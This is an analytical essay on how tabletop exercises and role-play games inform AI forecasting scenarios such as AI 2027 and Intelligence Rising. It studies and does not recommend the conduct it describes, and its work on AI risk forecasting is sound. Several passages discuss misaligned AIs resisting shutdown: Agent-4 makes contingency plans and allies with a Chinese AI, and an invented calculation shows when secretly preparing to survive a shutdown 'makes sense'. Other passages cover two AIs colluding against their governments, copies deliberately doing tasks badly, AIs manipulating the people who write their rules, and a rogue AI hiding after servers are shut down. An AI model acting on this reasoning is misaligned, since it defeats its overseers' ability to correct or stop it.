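The players at The Curve were more willing to compromise and agreed on a loose pause. If that session influenced the treaty, it was not simply copied, but it might have shown that leaders can agree on a pause but not on how to enforce one, which is close to the December problem in the story.

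### A bargain between AIs

In the race ending, the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, realises in early 2028 what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same if it had the chance. The two AIs want different things, but they agree to support each other against the humans. In 2029 they persuade both governments to replace them with a jointly designed successor, which in fact serves the two AIs.

The AI Futures Project supports this with an argument about incentives. Each side replaces its AI with the new one in stages while the other side watches. If one side breaks the agreement when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own computers that already run the new AI, as well as everything its opponent has. Cheating becomes more dangerous as the replacement continues, so neither side needs to trust the other.

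The argument contains no mention of a session, and the exercise is poorly suited to testing it because one player usually acts as the AI. Unless the facilitator or another player takes over DeepCent-2, that player would have to negotiate both sides of a bargain between the two systems.

By mid-2028, Agent-5 is far beyond human geniuses in every field, while DeepCent-2 was only mildly superhuman at the start of the year, so a reader could reasonably ask why Agent-5 would share anything. With two players pursuing opposing goals, the exercise might have produced a more detailed answer.

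### What happened in play but not in the story

The story includes cyberattacks, which happened in every session. It has no invasion of Taiwan and no world war, though some sessions did.

This may be because the writers' rule was to choose the most likely next step. Suppose, as a made-up example, that players invaded Taiwan in three sessions out of ten. A writer following that rule would keep the cyberattacks but leave out the invasion, even though it was not a remote possibility.

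A story written this way will usually be calmer than the sessions behind it. If five crises each had an independent 30% chance, the writer would have a sensible reason to leave out each one, but only about one session in six would avoid all five (0.7^5 is about 17%).

The authors may also have had practical reasons to avoid a world war in the scenarios. A war could destroy data centres and chip factories, and they would then have had to forecast its course as well as the development of superintelligence. In the slowdown ending, they had another reason to avoid a war because they were looking for a route that left humans in control.

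This explanation fits one omission less well. According to the podcast by Boeree and Kurganov, many sessions end with a single person taking over the world, but neither ending of AI 2027 does. The slowdown ending comes closest. In November 2027, a few powerful people are tempted to give the AIs secret instructions to serve them. The AI Futures Project gives reasons why nobody does. Some are unwilling, and others fear that their allies or the AIs will betray them. OpenBrain has also rebuilt its AI so that researchers can read its reasoning, which makes such loyalty harder to hide. The Oversight Committee then lets all its members see one another's conversations with the AI.

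Perhaps no single version of the takeover was common enough to include, with the President winning in one session and a chief executive in the next. The authors may also have thought that players seize power more readily than real officials would, or they may have preferred a small ruling group because it raises the same concern about concentrated power. They have not explained which of these reasons, if any, was decisive.

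### Plan A and scenario scrutiny

AI 2027 was a prediction, and it promised later work with recommendations quite different from either of its endings. Plan A, published by the same team in July 2026, describes a course they want governments to take.

That month, Axios' *First look* (2026) covered a plan that Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027, helped to explain. The plan would spread AI development over many years, perhaps a decade. Larsen fears it could otherwise take a single year. The plan calls for a deal among all major powers and a verified slowdown by the United States and China. Companies in several countries would keep building more capable systems, but slowly. The extra time is meant to reduce the risks of losing control of AI, concentrating power in too few countries and companies, and causing massive job losses before governments can respond.

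Critics can fairly reject a forecast because the US government would never do what it describes. A recommendation can assume that the US government follows it, but it still needs an argument that it would work if other governments and companies pursue their own interests.

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* suggests that people with a policy proposal test it by trying to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. If they can't, the proposal probably has a serious gap.

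Several of its examples show what such a story can reveal:

- **A goal with no next step.** "Beat China to AGI" leaves open what the United States does with its lead. A story has to cover the year in which America has AGI and China is racing to catch up.

- **A misleading comparison.** Retraining helped workers in some earlier waves of automation. In a story where AI can do all knowledge work, the writer has to name the jobs that the workers move into, and explain why AI would not soon do those as well.

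- **A policy that misses the main problem.** Suppose that Congress makes AI companies liable for harm. In the position that OpenBrain faces in AI 2027, with a suspect Agent-4 and DeepCent two months behind, the law does little to change the choice. A supporter could reply that liability only has to solve part of the problem, and the post accepts this.

- **An actor who ignores their own interests.** Countries that sign an agreement on AI may look for ways to break it. A hopeful writer can forget to let them.

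The AI Futures Project recommends catching the last of these by asking whether the world in the story is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already taken the actions that best serve their interests, given what the others are doing and the limits they face. If an actor has an obvious better move, the writer should include it or explain why the actor misses it.

In a footnote, the post describes the scenarios from tabletop exercises as roughly in equilibrium, because each participant follows the incentives and goals of an assigned role. A lone writer has to remember to ask what would happen if the chief executive secretly wanted to be a dictator, but in an exercise, the person playing the chief executive may try to become one.

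This is a good reason to use role-play, but one session is weak evidence of equilibrium. Players who have half an hour to play through several months of events, like the distracted President at The Curve, will miss good moves, and nobody replays the turn to find them. Players would come closer to equilibrium if they could see the result and replay the turn until nobody wanted to change their choices.

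Real leaders may also not follow their incentives. A commenter on the post doubted that the idea applies to President Trump, whose decisions on tariffs and export controls seemed to the commenter to be driven by ego or whim. The post allows for actors who behave badly or ignorantly, as long as the story makes the reason explicit. That requires the writer or player to know something about the leader as well as the country's interests.

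The post also lists drawbacks of the method. Writing a detailed story can make the writer overconfident, because people tend to rate events as more likely when they can easily imagine them. Readers may argue about details that do not affect the plan. A policy might also work in one story and fail in others, so the project recommends writing several with different starting conditions. Even then, a plausible success story is only a minimum requirement, just as a construction firm must submit a blueprint with its bid but needs more than that to win the contract.

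### Kwa's two games

Kwa played one session that resembled Plan A and another that reversed the two governments' positions. The sessions show what tabletop exercises might add to a plan like Plan A.

In the session that resembled Plan A, the US government was much more worried about AI and much more competent than Kwa and the other players expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. The pause held, and the humans won easily.

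In the other session, "Optimal China", China was the worried and competent government. It considered both human extinction and American dominance through AI unacceptable. Players portrayed the AI companies, the safety community and Europe as they expected these groups to behave. The AI player drew the AI's goals from a mixed set. This time the AIs won easily.

Kwa attributes the difference to what each government could expect if negotiations failed. The United States had more computing power and international influence. Without a deal, it would probably win the race, with some risk of an AI takeover. China would probably lose, so it was happy to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. China also had a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil would not support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

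China could not use the same pressure when it was the one asking for a pause. In "Optimal China", even if it was ahead on safety and put all its resources into closing the gap in computing power, it had nothing to offer a leading United States that did not care about the risk of takeover.

**Example – When both sides can gain from a pause**

This example uses invented numbers and sets the value of the whole future at 100. If the race continues, the United States has a 70% chance of winning and taking everything, and there is a 30% chance that a misaligned AI takes over and both countries get nothing. Racing is therefore worth 70 to the United States and nothing to China.

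A pause cuts the chance of takeover to 10%, which leaves 90 percentage points for the United States and China to divide. The United States is better off with any share above 70 points, and China with any share above zero, so a deal could give China up to 20.

If American leaders believe there is no risk of takeover, they value the race at 100, and any deal that gives China something leaves them with less. Even if China has estimated the danger correctly, that makes no difference unless China can change American leaders' minds or make refusing a deal worse for them.

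AI 2027 had already described this situation. In November of its race ending, a frightened Chinese leader offers concessions, and an American President who thinks he is winning turns them down. The "Optimal China" game is consistent with that scene, but it was played after the story was published, so it cannot have inspired the scene. The project organised the game with assumptions similar to the scene's, which is a reason to be careful with the matches found earlier.

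Kokotajlo replied that China could have been bolder. He thought China was in a rough position, but wanted to replay the scenario to see whether China could win by pushing harder for a deal from the start. Kwa pointed out that there was little time for this, because play began about nine months before superintelligence.

They may both be right. In the invented example, China could gain a share by convincing American leaders that refusing would cut their chance of winning from 100% to 80%. Racing would then be worth only 80 to them, and they could concede up to 20. It is hard to find something China could do in nine months that would have this effect without starting a war, and Kokotajlo does not specify such a move in his reply.

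The claim about equilibrium does not hold for China if it had better moves and did not take them. The result then shows how one group played the position, and a more aggressive player might have done better.

Other events in "Optimal China" went beyond the negotiations:

- **Persuasion.** The AIs gained influence over the world before their ability to persuade was superhuman. Everyone who mattered needed AI advisers to keep up, and the AIs used conflicts between humans to advance their own goals. Kwa was not sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as they are in the game.

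- **Safety tests.** The AI sought power but kept to some ethical limits. The American companies mainly tested for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway, so they missed the problem.

- **Control of the computers.** One of the AIs' goals was to follow their developer's written rules, for which the players used OpenAI's. Human rights came first, followed by the instructions that an operator gives the system. During a power struggle at an American company, it therefore mattered who physically controlled the computers and wrote those instructions.

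- **Strikes on data centres.** Non-nuclear missiles destroyed much of the world's AI computing power, and Taiwan became more important as a result. If its factories add 5% to the world's stock each month and the strikes destroy 60% of that stock, the same monthly output adds 12.5% to what is left. (Both percentages are invented.)

The players also tried to represent many AIs with different goals, but the five largest groups controlled about 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. OpenAI's AIs began with 20% of the total and at one point had slightly more than half. In the scenario, OpenBrain also holds 20% in August 2027, and would hold 50% if it took over its rivals' data centres. These similarities may be a coincidence, or the organisers may have taken the game's starting numbers from the scenario.

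### Whether play changed Plan A

No public source shows that the tabletop exercises changed the published scenarios. In the clearest account of a change to the draft, the change came from writing it. The authors wanted the United States and China to pause before either had a superhuman coder. They noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify it, and that much of this technology did not exist. According to the AI Futures Project, they added an earlier point in the story where an urgent programme begins to develop it. Working through the problem also changed what they thought governments should prioritise now.

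A session could have exposed the same gap, for example if a player acting as China had asked how anyone would know whether the Americans had really stopped. But the published exercise starts with a superhuman coder already built, after the plan's deadline for a pause. The organisers would have had to start it earlier to test whether governments could agree in time.

Kwa's account does not give the date or start state of his first game. The game may have taken place while the authors were still drafting, and they may have learned something from it about how China would respond to an American proposal. They could not have learned whether an American government would make that proposal, because the organisers had assigned the United States unusually cautious and competent leaders before play began.

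## A human player in the role of the AI system

In the published exercise, one person chooses the AI system's moves, although within a few rounds the system should be better than that person at every kind of mental work. This role is harder to play than an unusually cautious US President, because most players have met cautious people but none has met a system that can out-think everyone in the room.

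Ordinary wargames have a milder version of this problem. A captain playing a general may plan worse than a general would, but someone at the table who knows how generals plan can point it out. Players can often recognise a better plan once they see one, but nobody at the table can show them the plan a superintelligence would make.

### Goals, plans and success

Three things about the AI have to come from somewhere: its goals, its plans, and its success in carrying them out.

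The AI system's goals are the easiest part of the role to decide without the player. Dice can choose them, as they do in the project's exercise, because picking a goal from a list takes no intelligence. The player still has to work out what the goal means in a particular situation.

Plans are much harder to hand over, because dice can choose between plans but a person has to write them first. A facilitator could give the AI's player other advantages, such as extra time, a second player, or a look at the other teams' plans, but the public descriptions of the exercise mention none of these. Extra time would close very little of the gap between the player and the AI. In the 2026 scenario about competing AIs, more than 300,000 automated researchers are working around the clock on a single project by November 2027. In two months they would do 50,000 years of work between them, while the player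 gets one 30-minute round.

The facilitator or a dice roll can decide whether a plan succeeds, as with a cyberattack, but the odds depend on how good the plan is. If the player offers a weak plan, the facilitator can treat it as weak, which makes the AI no cleverer than the player. Or the facilitator can assume that a real superintelligence would have found a better version and raise the odds. The AI then wins more often, but nobody has explained what the better version would be.

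An AI model could also play the role. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a wargame about a conflict in the Arctic in which an AI played Russia against a NATO team. The organisers limited what the AI could do, so that it faced realistic strategic constraints, and required it to make a single national decision each turn. A similar model could play Agent-4 and draft dozens of plans in the time a person takes to write one. But it would still be imitating something more capable than itself. NSI's limits also serve a different purpose, since they keep the AI's decisions close to those a human government might make.

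### Adler's session

Adler, who played the AI, describes the difficulty of the role. Once the dice had set the AI's values, he had to plan for a character that kept improving, even at training more powerful AIs. He admits that his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's would be.

His roll put the AI's survival ahead of what was right for humanity, but two players could act on that roll in opposite ways, because an AI in this exercise helps build its own replacement. If survival means that this particular model keeps running, the player should obstruct the next one. If it means that the AI's goals survive, the player should help build the next model and try to pass those goals to it, as Agent-4 does in AI 2027's race ending.

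The session also had a second AI, run by China, and he was surprised that rivalry and communication between the AIs mattered so much. The role would bring this out because a person playing one AI has to decide early on whether the other is a threat or a possible ally, while a reader of AI 2027 mostly follows two governments. The question is hard to avoid because China is already running a stolen copy in the start state.

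Adler published his account, *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, in June 2025. AI 2027 had been out for more than two months by then, and his group was exploring alternatives to its two published endings. His session therefore probably did not shape the story's bargain between the American and Chinese AIs.

### Why Agent-4 lets itself be shut down

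In AI 2027's slowdown ending, OpenBrain locks the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use and shuts Agent-4 down, and Agent-4 does very little to resist. A reader of the post announcing the scenario asked why. Agent-4 is better than the researchers at their own work, so it should know their methods for catching it and be able to predict when they would succeed. It also works on the company's cybersecurity, so it could see the staff discussing what they had found.

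One of the authors answered that this was a good objection. He had considered it before and decided to keep the story, because he could see several ways for it to make sense:

- Agent-4's abilities might be uneven. It could be superb at AI research but not good enough at corporate politics to be sure of getting its way.

- If Agent-4 could get its way through politics and persuasion, the race ending already shows that happening. The objection would then be a reason to think the slowdown ending less likely.

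- The committee might decide to lock the memory out of Agent-4's sight, and act before it could react.

- Trying to escape or hack the data centres earlier, while researchers were still collecting evidence, would have been extremely risky.

The reader replied that doing nothing was risky too, at least if the slowdown ending had a significant probability. Agent-4 had safer options, and the story needed to explain why it took none of them. It could have prepared to survive a shutdown, let a competitor obtain a copy in a way it could deny, or quietly influenced the people who would decide. The reader also doubted that the committee could keep its own plan secret, because locking the memory would take planning, coding and testing, and Agent-4 was responsible for security.

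The author then wrote that "none of this happened in our wargames" but conceded that the players might have lacked imagination. He agreed that the strategies were plausible but was not sure they were low-risk. The first two seemed riskier to him than influencing people, which he had already said might make the slowdown ending less likely. He called the objection the best the team had received so far.

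**Example – When doing nothing is the riskier choice**

The numbers here are invented. Agent-4 expects a 40% chance that the committee will shut it down if it does nothing. It could secretly take a precaution that would let it survive a shutdown, but if anyone discovers the precaution, the committee will certainly shut Agent-4 down and make sure nothing survives.

Agent-4 faces a 40% risk of shutdown if it does nothing. The precaution's only risk is discovery, so Agent-4 should take it unless it thinks discovery is more than 40% likely. If the chance of a shutdown were only 5%, the precaution would make sense only if discovery were less than 5% likely, and Agent-4 would have a much better reason to do nothing.

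The closer the committee is to shutting Agent-4 down, the harder it is to explain why Agent-4 does nothing. In both endings of AI 2027, the committee splits 6–4, so an AI with any ability to predict the humans would have seen that it might lose.

The author's best answer is that Agent-4's abilities are uneven. This fits awkwardly with the race ending, where the same AI starts from the same month and gets what it wants. Luck could explain the difference, since two votes separate the endings, but not why Agent-4 prepared nothing in case the vote went the other way.

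### What absence from play can justify

The author acknowledged this evidence's main weakness, but his remark still raises the question of what a writer can conclude when players never try something.

A session tests the shutdown passage only if the dice make the AI misaligned and the humans then come close to switching it off. If half of about 25 sessions had a misaligned AI and half of those came close to a shutdown (both shares are invented), only about six sessions would test the passage, with perhaps one AI player in each. Even a few dozen sessions can miss something fairly common.

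The absence of precautions supports the author's view that resistance was not worth the risk for Agent-4, but only if players considered a precaution and decided that it was too dangerous. He does not report whether any did.

A simpler reason to doubt the evidence in this case is that one reader thought of three kinds of countermove while commenting on a post, and an AI that surpasses every researcher at OpenBrain would presumably have thought of them too. If the players did not think of them, that is evidence about the players, and the writers should not use it to decide what Agent-4 would do.

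This weakness affects some roles more than others. If experienced officials repeatedly play the President and never consider some option, a real President may well overlook it too. The same inference does not hold for the AI, because the character's main advantage is seeing options that people miss.

### A scenario in which Agent-4 acts

In comments published with the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* in early 2026, Kokotajlo concedes that the slowdown ending is flawed because Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies". He thinks Agent-4 would realistically find some way to resist.

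Steven, who signs with only that name and is not Adler, wrote the 2026 scenario in ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, a research training programme. Kokotajlo and Lifland were heavily involved in choosing what happens in it.

In the new story, Agent-4 realises in September 2027 that OpenBrain may find it out, and makes contingency plans. It treats simply escaping as a last resort, because it would have little computing power, no excuse if caught and no powerful allies. Instead, it lets a Chinese theft succeed and allies with the leading Chinese AI.

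The President still orders Agent-4's shutdown in October, after it and Elara-3, a rival company's AI, test each other. By then Agent-4 has allies in China, and it soon has copies elsewhere. In November it offers its services to the leaders of several dozen countries, and more than a dozen governments start using it. Tensions rise until Iran attacks a data centre in December. The AIs then negotiate a settlement in which the two misaligned AIs leave Earth alone and take three quarters of the rest of the universe.

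Several of these moves resemble what the reader had suggested, although the scenario does not credit the exchange.

The vote in AI 2027 looks less decisive when Agent-4 gets to act. In the 2026 scenario, the American government makes the safer choice and orders the shutdown, but Agent-4 has prepared for it and still ends up with a quarter of space.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of that one change, because in this story OpenBrain also has two close competitors, alignment is slightly easier, the US government is somewhat more competent, and the AIs are better at persuasion. The competitors matter a great deal, because one of them builds Elara-3, which turns out to be aligned and helps the United States catch up. If Agent-4 resisted in the original story, where OpenBrain has no close American competitor, humans might do much worse.

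The published commentary does not trace any event in the scenario to a session. Steven describes changing two main assumptions and extrapolating from there. He first tried an ending without a jointly designed AI to enforce the treaty, then one in which that AI protected the interests of many nations. Both ran into problems, so he borrowed the joint AI from AI 2027. He is unsure whether the two endings are similar because of something real or because he lacked imagination, a doubt the AI 2027 author also had about the players.

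Steven thought it was hard to say whether the settlement would hold or collapse into a world war. He chose to have it hold largely because that was easier to model.

The tabletop exercises do appear in Kokotajlo's verdict on the finished story. He found the months of upheaval followed by a grand treaty a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic. But he took the pattern seriously because "things like this happen quite often in the TTX's we run". (A TTX is a tabletop exercise.)

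This remark is unusually direct evidence that an AI 2027 author uses tabletop exercises to judge a plot. He was sceptical on his own judgement, and the sessions made him less so. The remark also suggests that treaties come up in the exercises more often than the few published accounts show. However, it applies to the general course of events, and he does not say that AI players in the sessions resisted a shutdown as Agent-4 does.

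Kokotajlo also writes that he had not carefully considered how two misaligned AIs might cooperate if China stole Agent-4 and had its own AI study it. By then the project had run dozens of sessions of an exercise that begins with a stolen AI. Apparently a written scenario, rather than those sessions, drew his attention to this question.

### Success without a plan

Players and facilitators can also make the opposite mistake and let the AI succeed at whatever it needs to do.

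*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, describes a session in Washington based on AI 2027. The AI openly went rogue, and the players responded about as forcefully as anyone could, agreeing internationally to shut it down and unplugging all the servers. This took a few months, and in that time a very capable AI hid itself on a few computers.

At the end, the players largely agreed that the AI would probably find a way to expand its power, perhaps through social engineering (tricking people into giving it access), hacking, or "something we'd never even think of". They concluded that humanity had lost, although nobody had described how the AI would win.

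There is a reasonable case for judging the session this way. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can predict the result without predicting any of the moves. Someone who wouldn't expect to lose until they could see the winning moves would underestimate stronger opponents.

But the prediction also depends on the position. A grandmaster with only a king left cannot beat a beginner who still has a queen. An AI hiding on a few computers, with the world's data centres switched off, may be in a similarly weak position, and its intelligence alone does not determine whether it can recover.

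The 2026 scenario makes a much less generous assumption. Agent-4 avoids relying on escape alone because it would then have very little computing power. Even later, with the Chinese AI as an ally and more than a dozen governments using it, the two AIs estimate only a 10% chance of taking over.

Part of the difference is that the Washington players had switched off every AI that might have competed with the rogue one, while the United States in the scenario still has Elara-3. The Real AI post also argues that the outcome depends critically on what a rogue AI is up against. It is less certain about relying on friendly AIs as the remedy, since that could mean racing to give them more and more power.

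Persuasion is particularly awkward to rule on. If the AI player has to persuade the President's player, the AI is only as persuasive as the person playing it. The facilitator can instead rule that the President agrees, but then the facilitator decides how persuasive the AI is, and the President's player loses control of the character.

That ruling can determine whether the developers keep control or the AI takes over without ever disobeying them. Kwa describes how an AI can follow its developer's rules, accept correction and still become dangerous, simply by influencing the people who write the rules until they change them to suit its goals.

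A facilitator could ask the AI player which resources a plan uses, whom the AI has to deceive and how long the plan would take. A plan with a gap could still succeed, because a real superintelligence might be able to fill the gap, but the facilitator would record the AI's success at that step as an assumption. A writer using the session could then decide whether to accept the assumption, instead of mistaking it for something the players had worked out.

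### A few factions or very many

The person playing the AI also has to represent more than one AI system. AI 2027 concentrates on a single leading American company, but the exercises are more detailed. In a comment on *Thoughts on AI 2027*, one of the scenario's authors writes that "in our wargames we don't lump them all together", apparently referring to the leader's competitors. The same author had come to think the race was closer than AI 2027 suggests, but still thought a lead of a couple of months was a reasonable guess for a few years from then. Each additional company may have its own AI, which may run as a huge number of copies.

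A commenter on Kwa's account of the "Optimal China" game objected to treating the many copies of an AI model as a few agents. The commenter expects most of a future AI's goals to come from the instructions and software around the model, as they do today, with the developer's general rules mainly setting limits. On this view, copies of the same model that work for different people are different AIs. There could be thousands or millions of them, equally intelligent but with separate goals, so a game with one to four AIs leaves out most of the possible conflicts.

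One participant replied that the game was probably about as decentralised as the commenter expected, but that computing power was very unevenly distributed. All the copies in OpenAI's data centres had essentially the same instructions, perhaps with a few variants designed to work together. The participant therefore thought it reasonable to model one to four factions and a crowd of minor AIs that could cause trouble or raise the alarm but had no significant power.

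Another reply described how this worked in different phases of play. While the leading model was not public, one AI with nearly half the world's computing power was far ahead of the rest. Later, the public had access to the best models too. The public's AIs did not change the outcome, but the player thought they could have if there had been a pause.

A pause might matter because it could leave the minor AIs with slightly more than half of the computing power still running. Suppose the five largest factions hold 90% of the world's AI computing power, roughly their share in that game, and a pause switches off nine tenths of their machines, about the share that the treaty in the 2026 scenario initially shuts down worldwide. The large factions would keep 9% of the original total, and the minor AIs would keep their 10% if they escaped the pause. The minor AIs would still have to cooperate to use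 it.

The two sides of this dispute disagree about whether copies with the same weights keep working together when different people give them instructions, not about who owns the computers. The 2026 scenario assumes they do. Agent-4 can stop its hosts from changing its goals, and it refuses tasks that would work against those goals or deliberately does them badly. It therefore remains a single agent, even though India and Pakistan are both using it. If the commenter is right, the Indian and Pakistani copies might work against each other.

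Kokotajlo seems to expect few factions. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he describes a future directed by "the values of one to 10 minds", and says that nobody yet knows how to specify those values. An organiser with this view would naturally design a game around a few powerful AIs, so the game could not be used to confirm the view.

Kwa's session could not settle the question either. AIs with different instructions often came into conflict, but that was the AI player's decision. Organisers could learn more by giving two copies of the same AI to separate players, with different instructions and no order to cooperate.

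## What repeated sessions can establish

Suppose organisers ran such a game and the two copies worked together anyway. The organisers would then know that cooperation can happen under their rules. They would have to run the game again to find out whether it usually happens, and many more times to estimate how often.

The AI Futures Project's main count for AI 2027 is about 25 sessions. How much a writer learns from the twenty-fifth session depends on what they want to know.

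### Possibilities, patterns and rates

A writer who runs sessions to find new ideas sees most of the common ones early. If players make a certain move in 10% of sessions, the writer has a 93% chance of seeing it at least once in 25 independent sessions (1 - 0.9^25), and a less than 1% chance of first seeing it in the twenty-fifth.

Rare moves can take many sessions to appear. A move that players make in 2% of sessions has only about a 40% chance of appearing at least once in 25 sessions. If a hundred different moves are each that rare, players will still make about one new move, on average, in the twenty-fifth session.

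Finding a recurring pattern takes fewer sessions, but they should vary. If the head of the leading company has refused a pause in six sessions, a seventh refusal from similar players adds little. The writer would learn more by changing something, such as the facilitator, the players' backgrounds or the size of the company's lead, and checking whether the refusals continue. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) uses a classification of policy games by Bartels with a separate category for this, "alternative conditions" games.

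Estimating a rate takes the most sessions. If players invaded Taiwan in 5 of 25 independent sessions, the estimate would be 20%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 41%. A writer who includes only the most likely next step would leave the invasion out whether the rate was 7% or 41%, but an official deciding how much to spend on preparing for one would want to know which figure was closer to the true rate.

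### Intelligence Rising

The best-documented series of AI role-play games is Intelligence Rising, which grew out of the game that Avin and colleagues described in 2020. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cover almost 200 hours of play across 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

They used a structured version of that game, usually with two government teams, two company teams and a simplified technology tree. In each two-year turn, a team chooses a few policy actions of any kind and divides its research effort along the tree. Teams commit to their choices without seeing the others'. The facilitator then works out the results of all the moves together, using each team's budget and its scores for soft, hard and cyber power.

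The top of the tree is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that builds it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe. This game has formal victory conditions for each team and conditions under which everybody loses, unlike the AI Futures Project's exercise, as far as that exercise's rules are public.

A full game takes four to five hours. Gruetzemacher said in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) that the team had tried hard to shorten it and "it just doesn't work", although an abbreviated version takes about three hours.

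Five of the 43 games took place at effective altruism conferences, where many attendees already worry about AI, and had 20 to 60 players each. The other 38 were for existing groups such as university courses, think tanks, AI companies and insurers, usually with 8 to 12 players. Most players worked in AI development or governance in at least 10 of the 43 games, and were training to do so in another 15.

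#### How the facilitators reached their findings

The findings come from Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, who helped design the game and ran all 43 sessions between them. After each game, facilitators were supposed to fill in a form describing the main events and ranking how strongly 11 themes had featured. They did so for 17 games, or 40%. They also wrote a report for the client for about a quarter of the games.

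Their colleague Alexander Saeri, who had not run any of the games, gave each facilitator a document of that facilitator's own forms. Each facilitator separately listed answers to three questions: what decision makers need to know, what kept happening in the games, and how running them had changed their own views. Saeri then led a session in which the three sorted their answers into groups and named each group. This is a form of structured elicitation, which collects expert judgements in steps so that the experts do not simply copy one another.

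The answers about recurring events fell into 12 groups. The facilitators mostly describe how often things happened in words instead of counts:

| What happened | How often, according to the facilitators |
|---|---|
| Someone stole AI weights or research secrets | Among the most common events across all games |
| Companies raced each other when research was public | Almost always |
| More than one team built radically transformative AI on the last turn | Often |
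| The side that was behind attacked to stop the leader | Quite a few games |
| China invaded Taiwan and took its chip factories | Around a third of the most recent games |
| Someone broke an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly | Usually, in the few games that had one |
| The US government used the Defense Production Act | Very rarely |
| A team that had built radically transformative AI delayed using it over imminent safety concerns | Never |

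These results provide a limited outside check on AI 2027. Theft of AI weights matters in both the games and AI 2027. Taiwan also comes up often in the games, and the facilitators say it matters but doesn't usually decide the outcome, much as in AI 2027.

Intelligence Rising and AI 2027 match less closely on the Defense Production Act. The US government uses the Act in AI 2027's slowdown ending, but the facilitators of Intelligence Rising think companies in the game avoided it because they had become so rich and influential by the late stages. This is some reason to doubt that rival companies would give in as easily as they do in AI 2027, although the game and the story set up the companies differently.

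#### How far to trust the patterns

Some patterns come from the players. China and the Chinese technology company Tencent were separate teams, and nobody told them to cooperate, but their players spent most turns planning together at the same table. Other patterns owe more to the game's design. Governments usually fell behind the technology, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that they built the game so that this would happen unless governments acted early. Repeated sessions can therefore establish that most government players did not escape the problem, but not that real governments face a problem of the same size.

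The designers also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected in reality, partly to prepare players for surprises. They later found the faster schedule closer to what happened than their own estimates. That may reflect good judgment or luck on their part, but the players did not set the schedule, so the 43 games that used it add no evidence that it is right.

The facilitators acknowledge several limits of their study. They designed the game, ran it, interpreted it and wrote the paper. They sometimes ruled differently on similar actions, such as nationalising a company, and they shared lessons between games, so their recollections are not independent. Players were mostly young, well educated, fairly affluent, and from Europe or North America. The game also leaves small companies in the background, even though startups have built many of the leading AI products.

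For most games, the study depends at least partly on memory, which is more reliable for some findings than for others. A team that built the most powerful AI in history and declined to use it would have been memorable, so the facilitators are probably right that this never happened. They are less likely to remember accurately whether companies misled governments in half of the games or in three quarters.

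An account by someone who watched a session can include details that a summary of 43 games leaves out. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 players, including former government officials, academics and AI researchers. The US team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The account shows that the players chose the export ban and the moderator decided its effect on Taiwan, while the summary's statement that Taiwan "often comes up" doesn't separate players' decisions from moderators' rulings.

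Running the games also changed the facilitators' minds. They became much more worried that a country losing the race would start a war to stop the winner. They also became more willing to accept China winning if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. AI 2027 similarly credits its exercises with a better understanding of the strategic situation. These changes in understanding may be the main thing a writer gains from running dozens of sessions, but readers can judge them only if the writer says which events changed which belief.

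### One committee facing a fixed crisis

RAND, an American research organisation, has run a series of shorter "Day After" games, in which a group of usually 10 to 16 people discusses a crisis for two hours. The players need no preparation, so RAND can repeat a game with many groups.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, report on four runs of one scenario, with 50 players in total. The players acted as the US President's senior national security advisers, and the facilitator acted as the National Security Advisor chairing their meeting. They had two turns:

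1. A cyberattack on vehicles, robots, drones, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. The advisers have to recommend a response.

2. A week later, investigators establish that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories. The advisers meet again.

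In all four runs, the players' recommendations depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response, including steps to stop China from acting around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to secure networks. They did not think the United States could do both.

The organisers left the attacker unknown and invited the players to discuss who it was, so the fact that they did is less informative than their reasons for preferring one response over another. Nine of the 12 players in the third run were junior analysts, while all 11 in the fourth were current or former government officials, so a pattern that appears in both runs is less likely to reflect the habits of one type of player.

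A dedicated notetaker recorded each discussion, looking for the issues players argued about, the capabilities they wished they had, and the plans they thought somebody should have written in advance. The notes are more consistent than facilitators' memories, but Smith and colleagues do not use them to report how many players or groups preferred each response. They also changed the scenario slightly between runs, and are waiting to analyze trends until they have enough runs of one scenario.

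#### What a single team can and cannot show

Tabletop exercises are good for finding out why an actor might make a particular choice. Players have to persuade one another aloud, so an observer hears their reasons and doesn't have to guess them from a move. Every group also faces much the same crisis, because the facilitator doesn't have to decide whether an attack succeeds before the next turn can begin. Two groups that disagree are therefore answering the same question.

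The exercise cannot show how an opponent would respond, because a player who recommends threatening China does not face someone playing China in the next turn. The players are also advising the President, and none of them face the consequences of the decision after the two-hour session ends.

A writer could use this format for AI 2027's branch point, although nobody has reported doing so. A group of 10 to 16 people could fill every seat on the Oversight Committee, and the organisers could give each group the evidence the committee has in the story. After several sessions, the writer would know how often the groups voted to continue and which arguments changed votes.

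#### The rest of the series

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten runs with a total of 119 participants. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI is accidentally released and causes a pandemic.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026. Notetakers used a standard template, and the researchers used an internal AI tool to combine the results, which they then checked. In nearly every game, players warned that AI could eliminate jobs faster than retraining schemes and unemployment systems could respond.
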